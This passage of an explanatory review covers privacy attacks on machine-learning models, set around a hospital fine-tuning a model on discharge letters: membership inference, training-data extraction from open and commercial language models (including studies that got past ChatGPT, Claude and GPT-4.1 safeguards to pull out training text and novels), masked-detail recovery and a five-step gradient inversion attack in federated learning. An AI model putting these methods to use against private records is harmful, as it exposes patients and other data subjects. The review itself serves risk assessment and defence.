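An attack can also cause harm without establishing membership for certain. A 95% threshold would suit someone who had to prove membership to a sceptical third party. An employer choosing between two applicants need not be that sure, and in the Purchase-100 example a flag raises the probability of membership from 1% to 29%. In their retest of LiRA, Jebreel and colleagues accept that moderate precision does not remove the risk, because a flagged record may still be investigated further. This matters most when checking is easy, as it is for someone who can look in the person's medicine cabinet. If the data came from an HIV clinic, the 99 people wrongly flagged would also fall under suspicion.

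### What averages hide

The rates used so far are averages over a whole data set. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) had already objected to measuring privacy this way. They imagine a program that reveals whether one particular person is in the data and nothing about anyone else. It completely exposes that person, but it passes every test based on averages if the data set is large enough.

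Real data contain milder versions of the same problem. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training images, to measure how exposed each image was. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA detected about 4% of members overall, but it detected the most exposed image in 99.9% of the models trained on it. At those rates, a flag on that image would be right 91% of the time even if the attacker had initially put the chance that it was in the training data at 1%. The most exposed images were mislabelled or had odd content, such as people labelled "truck" or a boat on land.

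Exposure fell quickly further down the list, but the attack still caught 63% of the top 500 images, which made up 1% of the collection. This experiment cannot establish whether letters would behave like these images. If they did, about 200 of the hospital's 20,000 letters would be similarly exposed, probably including those of the patients with the strangest histories. Exploiting this would not be easy, because measuring a false positive rate of 0.1% for a single record takes thousands of models, and an attacker with a few dozen has to rely on the tails of the fitted bell curves.

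Averages can also make a defence look better than it is. Aerni and colleagues planted 500 mislabelled or otherwise unusual images as canaries, adapted LiRA to each of five defences, and found about ten times as much leakage as earlier evaluations had. A hospital that asks a supplier for a membership test should ask about the most exposed records as well as the average.

### Cost, and where the lines fall

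C4 treats an attack as too expensive if it needs two or more additional models. That is reasonable for a large language model built from scratch, since almost nobody outside the developer can afford even one copy. It is much less reasonable for small models. Carlini and colleagues needed six minutes to train one CIFAR-10 model, so 64 of them take under seven hours and 256 take about a day. The attack that failed only on cost needed 50 additional models, but each of those had only to read handwritten digits. (Its weakness was elsewhere: it found a single member.)

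A fine-tuned model falls between these cases. Suppose one run on 20,000 letters takes two hours on a rented machine at $3 an hour. Sixty-four runs then cost $384, and the attacker can reuse the comparison models for every candidate. RMIA would need even fewer runs. The *Critical Review* rates it as expensive because it needs many queries, but an attacker who holds the parameters can run them for almost nothing.

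Comparison models have to learn from data similar to the target's, and an outsider usually doesn't have thousands of discharge letters in the hospital's style. Carlini and colleagues found that LiRA worked just as well when the attacker's images were separate from the target's but of the same kind, and worse when they came from a different source. A former employee with an old backup, or another hospital in the same group, would be well placed to carry out the attack, but either might also have easier ways to learn about patients.

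The other cut-offs matter too, because loosening them would overturn the conclusion. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer call their cut-offs permissive and say that stricter ones would only strengthen it. On CIFAR-10, both LiRA and RMIA pass C1 and C3. They fail C2, which allows a shortfall of 5%, because the models they attacked were 90.0% and 92.4% accurate, while the best published model reaches 99.5%. Many organisations run models that are 10% worse than the best. If C2 allowed a 10% shortfall and C4 allowed a day of computing, both attacks would meet all four conditions, though LiRA would only just do so because its target is exactly at the 10-point limit for overfitting.

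Whether an attack counts as reliable also depends on which false positive rate a paper reports. The *Critical Review* judges LiRA on Purchase-100 at a rate of 0.1%, where it fails, and on CIFAR-10 at 0.001%, where it passes. When Jebreel and colleagues reran the attack on Purchase-100, it was much more selective at a false positive rate of 0.001%, catching 0.52% of members. If one candidate in ten is a member, that gives a precision of 98%, well above the threshold for reliability.

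### A retest on better-trained models

The survey mostly faults old experiments for attacking poor models, which doesn't show how well the attacks would work against good ones. The retest of LiRA addresses that question, so it is the stronger evidence. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer co-wrote both papers, and the sceptical case draws heavily on this one group. In the retest, Jebreel and colleagues gave the attacker 256 comparison models and data of the same kind as the target model's, and varied how the owner trained the target model.

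In the retest, the attacker also had to set the threshold using the comparison models. Researchers usually set it using the target model's scores on known members and non-members, which gives the attacker an advantage an outsider would not have. The precision figures below use thresholds set from the comparison models, aimed at a false positive rate of 0.001%. The share of members caught is still measured with the older method, which is more generous to the attacker.

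| CIFAR-10 classifier | Accuracy on new images | Members caught at 0.1% FPR | Precision, one in ten | Precision, one in a hundred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 93.6% | 10.3% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| With standard measures against overfitting | 94.1% | 2.7% | 90.9% | 66.5% |
| Those measures, and fine-tuned from a pre-trained model | 97.0% | 0.5% | 70.8% | 49.1% |

The safer models were also more accurate, so the owner lost no accuracy by using them. Precision fell partly because the borrowed thresholds did not produce the intended false positive rates. For the second model, the attacker aimed for a rate of 0.001% but got 0.033% on average, and the rate varied widely between targets.

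An attacker could lessen the problem by using a simpler version of LiRA, which assumes the same spread of results for every record. Against the second model, when one in ten of the tested records were members, this version had a precision of 96.7%, just above the 95% threshold, but it identified only 0.6% of members. Against the fine-tuned model, its precision was 83.5% and it identified 0.08% of members, or about one in 1,200.

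Rahmani and colleagues found a similar effect with one type of network. When they varied the training images in several ways at once, the share of training images correctly identified at a false positive rate of 0.1% fell from 19.6% to 0.18%, and accuracy on new images rose from 77% to 89%. This seems to contradict Carlini and colleagues, who found that more accurate models tended to be more exposed, and that exposure could differ a hundredfold between two models with the same gap between training and test accuracy.

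The retest suggests that loss is a better measure to compare than accuracy. The original-recipe classifier was only about six points more accurate on its training images than on new ones, but its loss on new images was 71 times as high. It usually classified both kinds correctly but was far more confident about those it had seen. In the second model, the loss was only 1.9 times as high on new images. Jebreel and colleagues recommend this ratio as an easily computed warning sign, and the hospital could calculate it if it had kept some letters out of training. The ratio is still an average, so a low value is little evidence that the patient with the rare disease is safe.

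LiRA's verdicts on individual records were also hard to reproduce. When the researchers retrained everything with different random choices, LiRA flagged a substantially different set of records. Its rankings of records from most to least exposed were more stable. But an attacker has only one target model and cannot retrain it to check whether LiRA would flag the same records again.

### Language models before and after fine-tuning

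The largest test on language models took more than 4,000 training runs. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained models of the GPT-2 design, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on web text, then attacked them using LiRA with 128 comparison models. To save money, earlier researchers had mostly attacked large language models without comparison models. Those attacks often did little better than chance, so nobody knew whether they were too weak or the models leaked little about their training data.

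The main measure was the AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen training record scores higher than a randomly chosen record that wasn't used in training. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. When the models went through their data once, as is common in large training runs, the AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699. Model size had no simple effect. The model with 85 million parameters was the most exposed, and the one with 489 million was the least.

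Even the attack's most confident answers were often wrong. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be members, 713 were, in a test where half of all the texts were members. If only one candidate in ten had been a member, about 22% of the texts above the same threshold would have been members. For many texts, changing the order of the training data was enough to reverse the decision. *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), the later version of the paper, reports that many of the decisions were statistically indistinguishable from a coin flip.

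Hayes and colleagues treat these results as an upper bound for attacks that use less compute, since a real outsider could not train 128 copies of a commercial model. The bound may not hold for models much larger than theirs.

The hospital's letters are probably easier to recognise than web text, because fine-tuning usually goes through a small data set several times. For a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. Repetition mattered even when the total amount of training stayed the same. A smaller model trained twice on half of its data had an AUC of 0.744, compared with 0.620 for one trained once on all of it. Texts that came late in training were also easier to recognise, and fine-tuning data come last.

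But a higher AUC did not make the attacker's most confident guesses more accurate. Hayes and colleagues found that, at the lowest false positive rates, the attack sometimes identified fewer members after later training passes than after earlier ones. Results for the small language model that Carlini and colleagues trained for 20 passes are consistent with this. The attack had a true positive rate of 1.4% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, so 61% of the records it flagged would be members if one candidate in ten were a member, and 12% if one in a hundred were.

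This is consistent with the retest's finding that fine-tuning protects, because the retest compared fine-tuning with training from scratch on the same private images. A pre-trained model had less to learn from those images. The hospital's letters probably benefit in the same way, but they are still more exposed than the web text used to pre-train the model. The hospital controls the number of passes over its letters. The retest's fine-tuned classifier needed only five, with strong measures against overfitting. A hospital that ran ten without such measures could not count on the same protection.

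A test on a whole letter can also miss what matters in it, because perhaps only a dozen of its several hundred tokens identify the patient or name the disease. Tao and Shokri therefore score each token separately, comparing it with all the other tokens the model could have produced in that position. If the hospital's model gives "HIV" a probability of 30% at some point in a letter and the comparison models give it 2% on average, the gain is 3.9 bits. The full score adds a term for how far the probabilities of the other tokens have shifted.

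Researchers compared membership scores for whole passages with scores for the private details in them, using GPT-2 models fine-tuned on text in which every private detail was marked. The two were only weakly related, and in the highest-scoring passages the models had mostly memorised harmless words. So a patient's letter may be flagged because the model memorised a template, and a letter that isn't flagged may still have left a phone number in the model. A hospital that knows where the names and diagnoses are can test those words directly. An outsider who doesn't know which words are private has to rely on the score for the whole letter.

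## Can training text be extracted from models in use?

Researchers have extracted long passages of training text from commercial language models, in one case nearly all of four novels. But most of that text was famous, and the researchers could recognise it because they had the originals. A private record that appeared only a few times in the training data is harder to extract, and an attacker who does extract one may be unable to tell whether it is real.

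An attacker can try to extract a discharge letter without already having a copy, which a membership test would require. Most experiments still start from the original text because researchers need it to check the model's output.

### How researchers measure extraction

The usual test splits 100 tokens of known training text into a prefix and a suffix of 50 tokens each (about 38 words). Researchers give the model the prefix and have it choose the most likely token at every step, which is called greedy decoding. They count the passage as extracted if the output matches the suffix exactly. At the hospital, this would mean typing in the first half of a paragraph from a real letter and checking whether the model produces the second half.

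Greedy decoding always gives the same output, while most services choose among likely tokens at random, so repeated attempts can produce different text. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) therefore counts a passage as extractable if n attempts would produce it at least once with a chosen probability. The probability p that one attempt succeeds is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in the suffix. It is usually tiny. Even a model that gives each of the 50 tokens a probability of 90% will produce the whole suffix only about once in 200 attempts. Over n independent attempts with the same prompt,

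probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

because (1 − p)^n is the probability that every attempt fails. If p is 0.1%, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of producing the passage at least once, and 3,000 have a 95% chance. Researchers who hold the parameters can calculate p directly instead of sampling.

The formula applies to a single passage, and using an average over many people as p can be badly misleading. In *PII-Compass*, Nakka, Frikha and colleagues (2024) extracted 0.92% of the target phone numbers with one query each, 3.9% with 128 queries and 6.86% with 2,308. If every number had had a 0.92% chance on every query, 128 queries would have found 69% of them. Evidently a few numbers were easy to extract, and most could not be extracted even with 2,308 queries.

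### Near matches

An exact-match test counts a passage as not extracted if a single comma is wrong. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. The most likely continuation from one Llama model matched the book except that it ended in an ellipsis instead of a full stop, so the greedy test missed it. The exact ending had a probability of 14.3%. Including endings that differed by up to five token changes raised the probability to at least 71.6%.

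There are too many near matches to add up all their probabilities, since changing at most two tokens out of 50 allows more than a trillion versions. The researchers instead follow the 20 most likely partial continuations at each step and add up the probabilities of those that end close enough to the original. The sum is a lower bound because the search may drop some near matches. The search takes about as much computation as generating 20 ordinary samples, while a reliable estimate from sampling alone can require 100,000 samples.

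They applied four versions of the test to passages from 10,000 Wikipedia articles in the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters:

| What counts as extraction | Exact match | Up to five token changes |
|---|---|---|
| The greedy output matches | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| A match has a probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The choice of test alone changes the result by a factor of four, and the difference grows with model size. On *The Great Gatsby*, counting near matches added 76 extractable passages for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 1,606 for the 70-billion-parameter one.

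Near matches are a better measure of leakage than exact matches for prose such as a discharge letter, because a copy with a misplaced comma still reveals the diagnosis. They work poorly for phone numbers, where one wrong digit makes the result useless.

### When a match is evidence of memorisation

A capable model will complete some sentences correctly without having seen them. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by testing OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after that data ended. When the model had to produce the last 10 tokens of a passage, it did so exactly for 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of the new ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions could have been ordinary prediction. With the last 50 tokens, the figures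 were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that overlapped with the training data.

The researchers set a threshold using passages that the model has not seen. For example, if they want a false positive rate of at most 0.1% and have 5,000 unseen passages, they rank these by the probability the model gives to their suffixes and take the fifth-highest as the threshold. A passage from the training data counts as memorised only if its probability is higher. This keeps false positives within the chosen rate only if the two sets of passages are alike in everything except whether the model trained on them. Longer suffixes produced fewer matches, but those matches were better evidence of memorisation. After subtracting false positives at a rate of about 0.1%, the researchers found memorisation in 2.64% of the 50-token suffixes and 1.06% of the 10-token ones.

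A passage can pass this test and still be impossible to extract in practice. Cooper and colleagues compared the probabilities that Llama 3.1 70B gave to passages from *The Da Vinci Code* and from a novel by the same author that came out after the model's training. After removing quotations from earlier works, they found that 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* lay in passages with a higher probability than any in the newer novel. But the highest probability in the newer novel was only about 10⁻²¹. An attacker would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of producing a passage with that probability, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at 1,000 attempts a second. With 100,000 attempts per passage, the attacker could expect to extract 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* exactly, or 18.7% with near matches included.

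The hospital's model may likewise retain much more about its patients than a doctor could learn by asking it questions. Someone at the hosting company who already has a letter could still use these faint traces to test whether it was in the training data.

### Books in open models

The largest study of single works is *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, by Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025). It covers 200 books and 14 models whose parameters anyone can download. The books come from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers used for training. The researchers chose 100 at random and 100 deliberately, including popular titles and works by authors who had sued Meta. They moved a window of 100 tokens through each book in steps of 10 characters, and counted text as extractable if it lay in a suffix that the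 model had at least a 0.1% probability of generating.

Averages gave little idea of what happened to particular books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, but essentially all of George Orwell's *1984*. The differences between books and between models were just as large at a stricter threshold of 1%, as these two novels show:

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
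|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

All three models were trained on Books3. The larger Llama models had memorised far more of *Harry Potter* than the smaller ones, but almost the same amount of *Sandman Slim*. The most likely reason is that extracts from a famous book also appear on many other websites. In most cases, less than 2% of a book could be extracted.

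The researchers also gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few words of *Harry Potter* and got it to write out a nearly perfect copy of the whole book. To do this, they had to control how the model selected tokens, which they could do because they had its parameters.

Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, served as a check on the test. In a book of essays by Ta-Nehisi Coates, the only extractable passages were widely copied quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama. A match therefore shows that the words were in the model's training data, but not necessarily that they came from the work under test. For the same reason, a standard paragraph about wound care from the hospital's model would not reveal anything about any particular patient.

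### Text from commercial services

In 2021, Carlini and colleagues published the first study to extract training text from a large language model, OpenAI's GPT-2. Commercial services have since trained their models not to reproduce such text and added filters to block it. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) overcame ChatGPT's safeguards and made it produce training data 150 times as often as in normal use. They also extracted gigabytes of text from open models. The later conference version, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), describes two attacks that recovered thousands of training examples from ChatGPT and other commercial models.

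OpenAI does not publish its training data, so the researchers compared the output with a large collection of text that developers probably train on. They counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens, and the longest was just over 4,000 characters. Matches this long are convincing, but the researchers could confirm only text in their own collection, so a private letter reproduced by ChatGPT would not have counted.

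In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) looked for particular books instead. In August and September 2025, they tried to extract thirteen novels from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They gave each model a sentence or two from the start of a book and asked it to continue. If that worked, they kept asking for more, without supplying any other text from the book. Gemini and Grok continued the text when first asked, but the researchers first had to overcome safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1.

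To avoid counting chance resemblances, they included only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words, in the same order as in the book. These are the results for the first *Harry Potter* novel:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the requests to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
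| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The settings differed from model to model, so the table does not rank the models by risk. The *Harry Potter* results are also not typical. Claude produced at least 94% of three other novels, but most runs recovered 10% of a book or less. Extraction failed at the first step with all four models for one of the thirteen, a lesser-known romance called *The Duchess War*. It also failed at that step for a novel from July 2025, which the researchers had added as a control because none of the models could have trained on it.

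Even a low percentage can be a lot of text. GPT-4.1 reproduced about 3,200 words of *Harry Potter* before refusing to continue after the first chapter. The model may have memorised more, but this procedure could not get past the refusal.

Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about their results in September 2025 and found three months later that the procedure still worked on some of the systems. Providers can strengthen safeguards or withdraw a model, as Anthropic did when it removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat interface, but the memorised text remains in the model's parameters.

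### From famous books to private records

A patient's letter is much less exposed than *Harry Potter* if the model sees it only once. But slightly different copies also help a model memorise text. *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) found that a near-duplicate can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy, and that ordinary deduplication tools leave near-duplicates in place. At the hospital, this could affect a patient admitted six times whose doctors copied the history from one letter to the next with small changes. Fine-tuning for several passes also shows the model every letter again.

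Li and colleagues found that extracting text from models fine-tuned on Yale inpatient records depends heavily on how much of a record the attacker already has. When prompted with 50 tokens from a record, their fine-tuned medical model repeated 30 consecutive tokens of that record in 4.6% of cases, and it never did so before fine-tuning. With 500 tokens, which would already tell an attacker a great deal about the patient, the rate was 30.5%, compared with 8.8% before fine-tuning.

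Part of the increase after fine-tuning comes from the hospital's standard phrases. A fairer test would compare records in the training data with records left out of it, as Cooper and colleagues did with Wikipedia.

A hospital that builds on an existing model can also inherit text that model has memorised. Li and colleagues tested Me-LLaMA, a medical model trained on hospital notes from the MIMIC-III collection. It repeated 30 consecutive tokens from those notes in 15.3% of cases, while an ordinary Llama 2 model did so in 0.1%. Another medical model retained most of the passages it had memorised in earlier training after it was fine-tuned on exam questions. Of all the memorised passages the researchers found using long prompts, the model produced 87% both before and after fine-tuning.

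### Filling in names and dates

Suppose the hospital fine-tuned its model on complete letters, then shared copies of the letters with the names and dates blacked out. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *R.R.*, tested whether an attacker with such copies could use the model to fill the gaps. They fine-tuned four open models on court judgments, company emails and invented personal texts, making three passes over the data, then gave the attacker copies with the personal details masked.

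The attacker first asks the model 40 times to fill the gaps in the text and collects the names, dates or places it inserts. The attacker then puts each candidate into the text and ranks the candidates by the model's loss, adjusted for how likely each one is under the public starting model. The attacker needs token probabilities from the service and must know which starting model the owner used.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the top-ranked answer was right for 25.7% of the missing details in the judgments, 33.3% in the emails and 28.9% in the invented texts. The best earlier methods reached 13.5%, 19.1% and 11.7%. The first stage, which let the model use the words after a gap as well as those before it, produced nearly all of the improvement. For the judgments, ranking by loss alone was right almost as often, at 25.6%.

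These figures include lucky guesses. The attack worked best on places and worst on people's names, and Meng and colleagues point out that large cities are easy to guess. The company emails, from the collapsed energy firm Enron, have also been public for years, so the starting models may have been trained on some of them. Even so, an accuracy of one in four is high for deliberately removed details. At 40 queries each, the 4,692 missing details in the judgments would take about 188,000 queries, which a service's operator could notice and limit.

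The attack depends on a mistake the hospital can avoid. The models had trained on the complete texts, and only the attacker's copies had gaps. If the hospital removes a name from every letter before fine-tuning, the model cannot memorise it from them. The remaining danger is details that the removal software misses.

### Records made of codes

Some medical models train on sequences of codes for diagnoses, drugs and test results instead of letters. Tonekaboni and colleagues had warned that such models can make accurate predictions from general medical patterns, without having memorised a patient's records. In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish memorisation from this kind of prediction. They trained a model on the records of 228,508 hospital patients and ran each test both on those patients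 and on others whose records were not used in training.

In the first test, the model received part of a patient's history and predicted the next 100 codes. With a long history of 320 to 400 codes, it did only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points better on patients from the training data than on other patients.

The second test was closer to a real attack. The researchers took 300 training patients with a diagnosis of depression, gave the model just enough of each history to identify the patient uniquely, and generated 20 continuations for each. At the point in training with the best validation loss, 16.4% of the continuations contained the diagnosis, compared with 16.8% for 300 similar patients whose records were not in the training data, so there was no sign that the model had memorised the diagnoses. The short prompts and the limit of 1,000 new codes may have hidden some memorisation, because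 the diagnosis often comes late in a record.

For the third test, the researchers trained a second model after adding a random label, A or B, as a canary at the end of each patient's record. The model's preference for the right label gave an AUC of 0.549 for training patients and 0.500 for the others, so it had memorised a little overall but revealed almost nothing reliable about any one person. When they deliberately overfitted a model on only 1,000 patients, it recovered their labels almost perfectly, which shows that the test can detect strong memorisation.

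The result is reassuring for small models trained on large sets of records. The model tested had 49.5 million parameters and learned from 290 million codes, so it had little room to store individual histories. The hospital is fine-tuning a larger language model on only 20,000 letters, which contain names and phone numbers that can't be predicted from medical patterns, so its case is probably closer to the Yale experiments.

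### Telling a real record from an invention

An attacker trying to extract a famous book can compare the model's output with a published copy. A researcher testing a fine-tuned model can compare its output with the training set, if that is available. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) compared text generated by OLMo 2 with the 939,000 fine-tuning examples, which the model's developer had published. Someone who gets a paragraph about a patient from a hospital's model has no such copy to check it against.

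When Ahmed and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to continue *A Game of Thrones*, it wrote scenes with the right characters and events, but no 100-word passage matched the book. Someone who had never seen the novel could easily have taken these scenes for the real text. A discharge letter is easier to fake convincingly because it is more formulaic than a novel.

Repeating a prompt can help an attacker tell memorised text from invented text. For a 50-token passage to have a probability of 0.1%, its tokens must have an average probability of about 87%, so memorised text tends to come back in nearly the same words, while an invented story changes from one attempt to the next. The attacker can look for passages that keep returning, then check whether the public starting model produces them too. If it does, they probably come from public text. If only the fine-tuned model does, they come from the hospital's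 letters, but they may still be standard wording that appears in hundreds of them. To rule this out, the attacker can change the names in the prompt and see whether the passage stays the same.

This works best for long, distinctive passages. Suppose instead that the hospital's model gives a patient's real ten-digit phone number a probability of 0.1% after her name. An auditor who knows the number would have overwhelming evidence of memorisation, since a random guess would be right about once in ten billion. An attacker who samples 1,000 answers has a 63% chance of getting the number at least once, but it may be one of hundreds of different numbers, and the attacker couldn't tell which was real. If its probability were 30%, it would appear about 300 times and be obvious.

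An attacker can check some secrets directly, for example by trying a password or calling a phone number. Each check takes time and may alert the victim or lock the account, so a short list of candidates is much more useful than a long one.

A diagnosis is harder to check and easier to guess. In the experiment with coded records, Stibbe and colleagues also tested patients from the training data who had no diagnosis of depression, and 11.0% of the continuations still contained one. An attacker could compare the probability the model gives to "HIV" after a patient's real details with the probability it gives after the details of invented patients of the same age and sex. A large difference would be evidence that the model had memorised something, but it could come from the record of another patient with a similar name.

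An attacker who already has part of a letter is in a better position, because they can check whether the model completes the sentences they know. If it reproduces several of them word for word, the attacker has some reason to trust the other sentences it produces. Ronaghi and colleagues rank an attacker who holds fragments of a leaked note highest on their scale of access. The fragments would usually have to come from a breach of the letters themselves, though, and an attacker who got part of a letter that way may well be able to get the rest.

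## What can a party that takes part in training recover?

A party that takes part in training can sometimes recover whole records exactly, because it sees both the finished model and the numerical updates computed from the data. How much it recovers depends largely on how many records each update combines. The supplier of a starting model may never see an update, but it can tamper with the model so that it leaks the data later used to fine-tune it.

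Joint training in which the owners share updates but keep their data is usually called federated learning. If the hospital trained with five others, a server would send all six the current model, and each would compute an update to the parameters from its own letters. The server would average the six updates, apply the result and send out the new model, repeating the process for many rounds.

Each update comes from gradients. A gradient has one number for each parameter, which gives how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. A training step subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the parameters, which lowers the loss. Each hospital calculates its gradient from its letters, so the gradient carries information about those letters. Working back from a gradient to the data is called gradient inversion.

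### Recovering an input by division

The simplest recovery involves one training example and one layer of a network. The layer turns its input x into an output z = Wx + b, where W contains the weights and b the biases. For one output, with two inputs, this means

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

If w₁ increases by a tiny amount, z increases by x₁ times that amount. If b increases by a tiny amount, z increases by exactly that amount. If g is the rate at which the loss L changes with z, then

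gradient of w₁ = g·x₁, gradient of w₂ = g·x₂, gradient of b = g

Each weight gradient is therefore the bias gradient times the matching input, so dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the input. If the bias gradient is 0.2 and the weight gradients are 0.6 and −0.2, the inputs were 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 and −0.2 / 0.2 = −1. If those inputs were a patient's blood results, the attacker would have them exactly. The division fails only if the bias gradient is zero, which can happen when the training example does not activate that part of the network.

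A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes the embeddings to its layers. The table of embeddings is part of the model, so an attacker who recovers an embedding can look up its token. In some models, the gradient of this table is non-zero only for tokens that occurred in the training text, so an attacker can tell from it which words the text contained, but not their order.

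### Why real updates are harder to invert

Training normally averages the gradients of a batch of examples. Suppose the batch also contains a second patient, with inputs of 1 and 5 and a bias gradient of 0.6. This patient's weight gradients are 0.6 and 3.0. The two patients' gradients add up to 0.8 for the bias and 1.2 and 2.8 for the weights. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient now gives 1.5 and 3.5, a weighted average that matches neither patient. With 100 patients in the batch, the result is an average of up to 100 records.

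Hospitals may also take several training steps before sending anything. The server then sees only the total change in the parameters, which combines gradients calculated at different points in training. Researchers usually call this FedAvg, and use FedSGD for the simpler arrangement in which each participant sends the result of a single step.

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that lets the server compute the sum of the hospitals' updates without seeing any individual update, though *Learning to Invert* (2022) cites attacks that worked despite it. It also doesn't hide the combined result from the participants, who all receive the new model. A participant can subtract its own contribution from that result, which leaves the average of the other five updates if there are six hospitals, or the other hospital's update if there are two.

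### Images

Gradient inversion is usually harder than early demonstrations on photographs suggested. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, found that some attacks relied on strong assumptions and became much weaker without them. Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?*, judged the published attacks impractical when participants update their batch normalisation statistics, the running averages that many image networks use to rescale values. They also built a new attack that worked in that setting.

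*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack on modern image networks. The attack starts from random noise, calculates the gradient that this guess would produce, and adjusts the guess to bring its gradient closer to the real one. The test made the task easy by giving the attacker the gradient of a single image and its correct label. Even so, the attack recovered rough shapes and colours from only one of five modern classifiers, Swin-T. It recovered traces of colour from two others and produced little but noise for the last two.

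The attack recovered no recognisable images from three networks that locate objects in pictures when they trained in the normal way. For one of them, the researchers compared a small step from the attack's current guess towards the true image with ten random steps of the same size. In 97% of the comparisons, at least one random step improved the match between the gradients more than the step towards the true image did, so the gradients gave the attack almost no guidance.

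Small design choices in a network can determine whether an attack works. Valadi and colleagues compared two versions of the ResNet18 network of the same size that differed only in the order of some operations. The attack recovered recognisable content from one version and failed on the other. A hospital therefore cannot judge its exposure from the size or general type of its network.

Valadi and colleagues tested only attacks by a server that follows the rules, without altering the model or using another network that has learned what such images look like. They cite one attack that did use such a network, and it reconstructed full-size photographs from the type of model that resisted best in their own tests. Most of them work at Scaleout Systems, which sells federated learning software, so they have a commercial interest in the findings.

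### Private sentences from averaged updates

Text was long harder to recover than images, because an attacker cannot adjust a word gradually as they can a pixel. In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) say that searching for a text with a matching gradient is computationally demanding and unstable for modern language models. A faster approach uses the fact that each token adds at most one independent direction to a layer's gradient. The attacker can test whether a candidate token fits the directions present, but once the batch has as many tokens as the layer has dimensions, every candidate fits. In *SOMP*, Li and Li (2026) also name the mixing of signals in large batches and long texts as a main obstacle.

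In November 2026, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, reported a way past this limit. Their attacker is an ordinary participant who follows the rules and analyses the models that the server sends to everyone. The attack has five steps:

1. The attacker works out the average gradient from two successive models and subtracts their own part.
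2. They use the embedding table's gradient to find out which tokens the other participants' texts contained.
3. They assemble candidate sentences from those tokens, guided by the gradient and by what the model considers fluent.
4. They calculate the gradient that each candidate would have produced, and keep the candidate only if that pattern is present in the real gradient.
5. They subtract the contributions of the confirmed sentences, which makes the remaining ones easier to detect, and repeat the search.

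The attack recovered up to 80.2% of the other participants' sentences word for word, from averages that held up to four times as many tokens as the model had dimensions. In the main test, four participants each trained a model of 160 million parameters on 32 passages from film reviews, each at most 16 tokens long. The attacker recovered 100 of the 128 passages, 51 on the first pass and 49 by repeated subtraction, and accepted no false ones. Runs on half as many passages took 11 to 19 minutes on one graphics processor.

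Earlier attacks scored zero in the same tests, but the scoring was strict. One of them, DAGER, cannot recover the last token of a sentence, so even a sentence it otherwise recovered perfectly counted as a failure.

| Change to the main test | Passages recovered, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Participants limit the size of their gradients | 100 |
| Random noise added to the shared gradient | 0 at every level tested |
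| Server uses FedAdam, which rescales the change to each parameter | 0 |

Shrikanth and colleagues warn that the FedAdam result shows only that this version of the attack fails, since a future version could account for the rescaling. The noise is similar to the noise added in differential privacy, and is the more dependable defence.

The paper calls its setting FedAvg, but its attack assumes that each participant contributes one plain gradient per round, which other researchers would call FedSGD. Shrikanth and colleagues still report the same recovery in 20 tests with different learning rates and numbers of local steps. This is probably because small steps barely change the parameters, so the sum of several gradients is close to a multiple of one gradient. If so, local steps offer less protection than people often expect.

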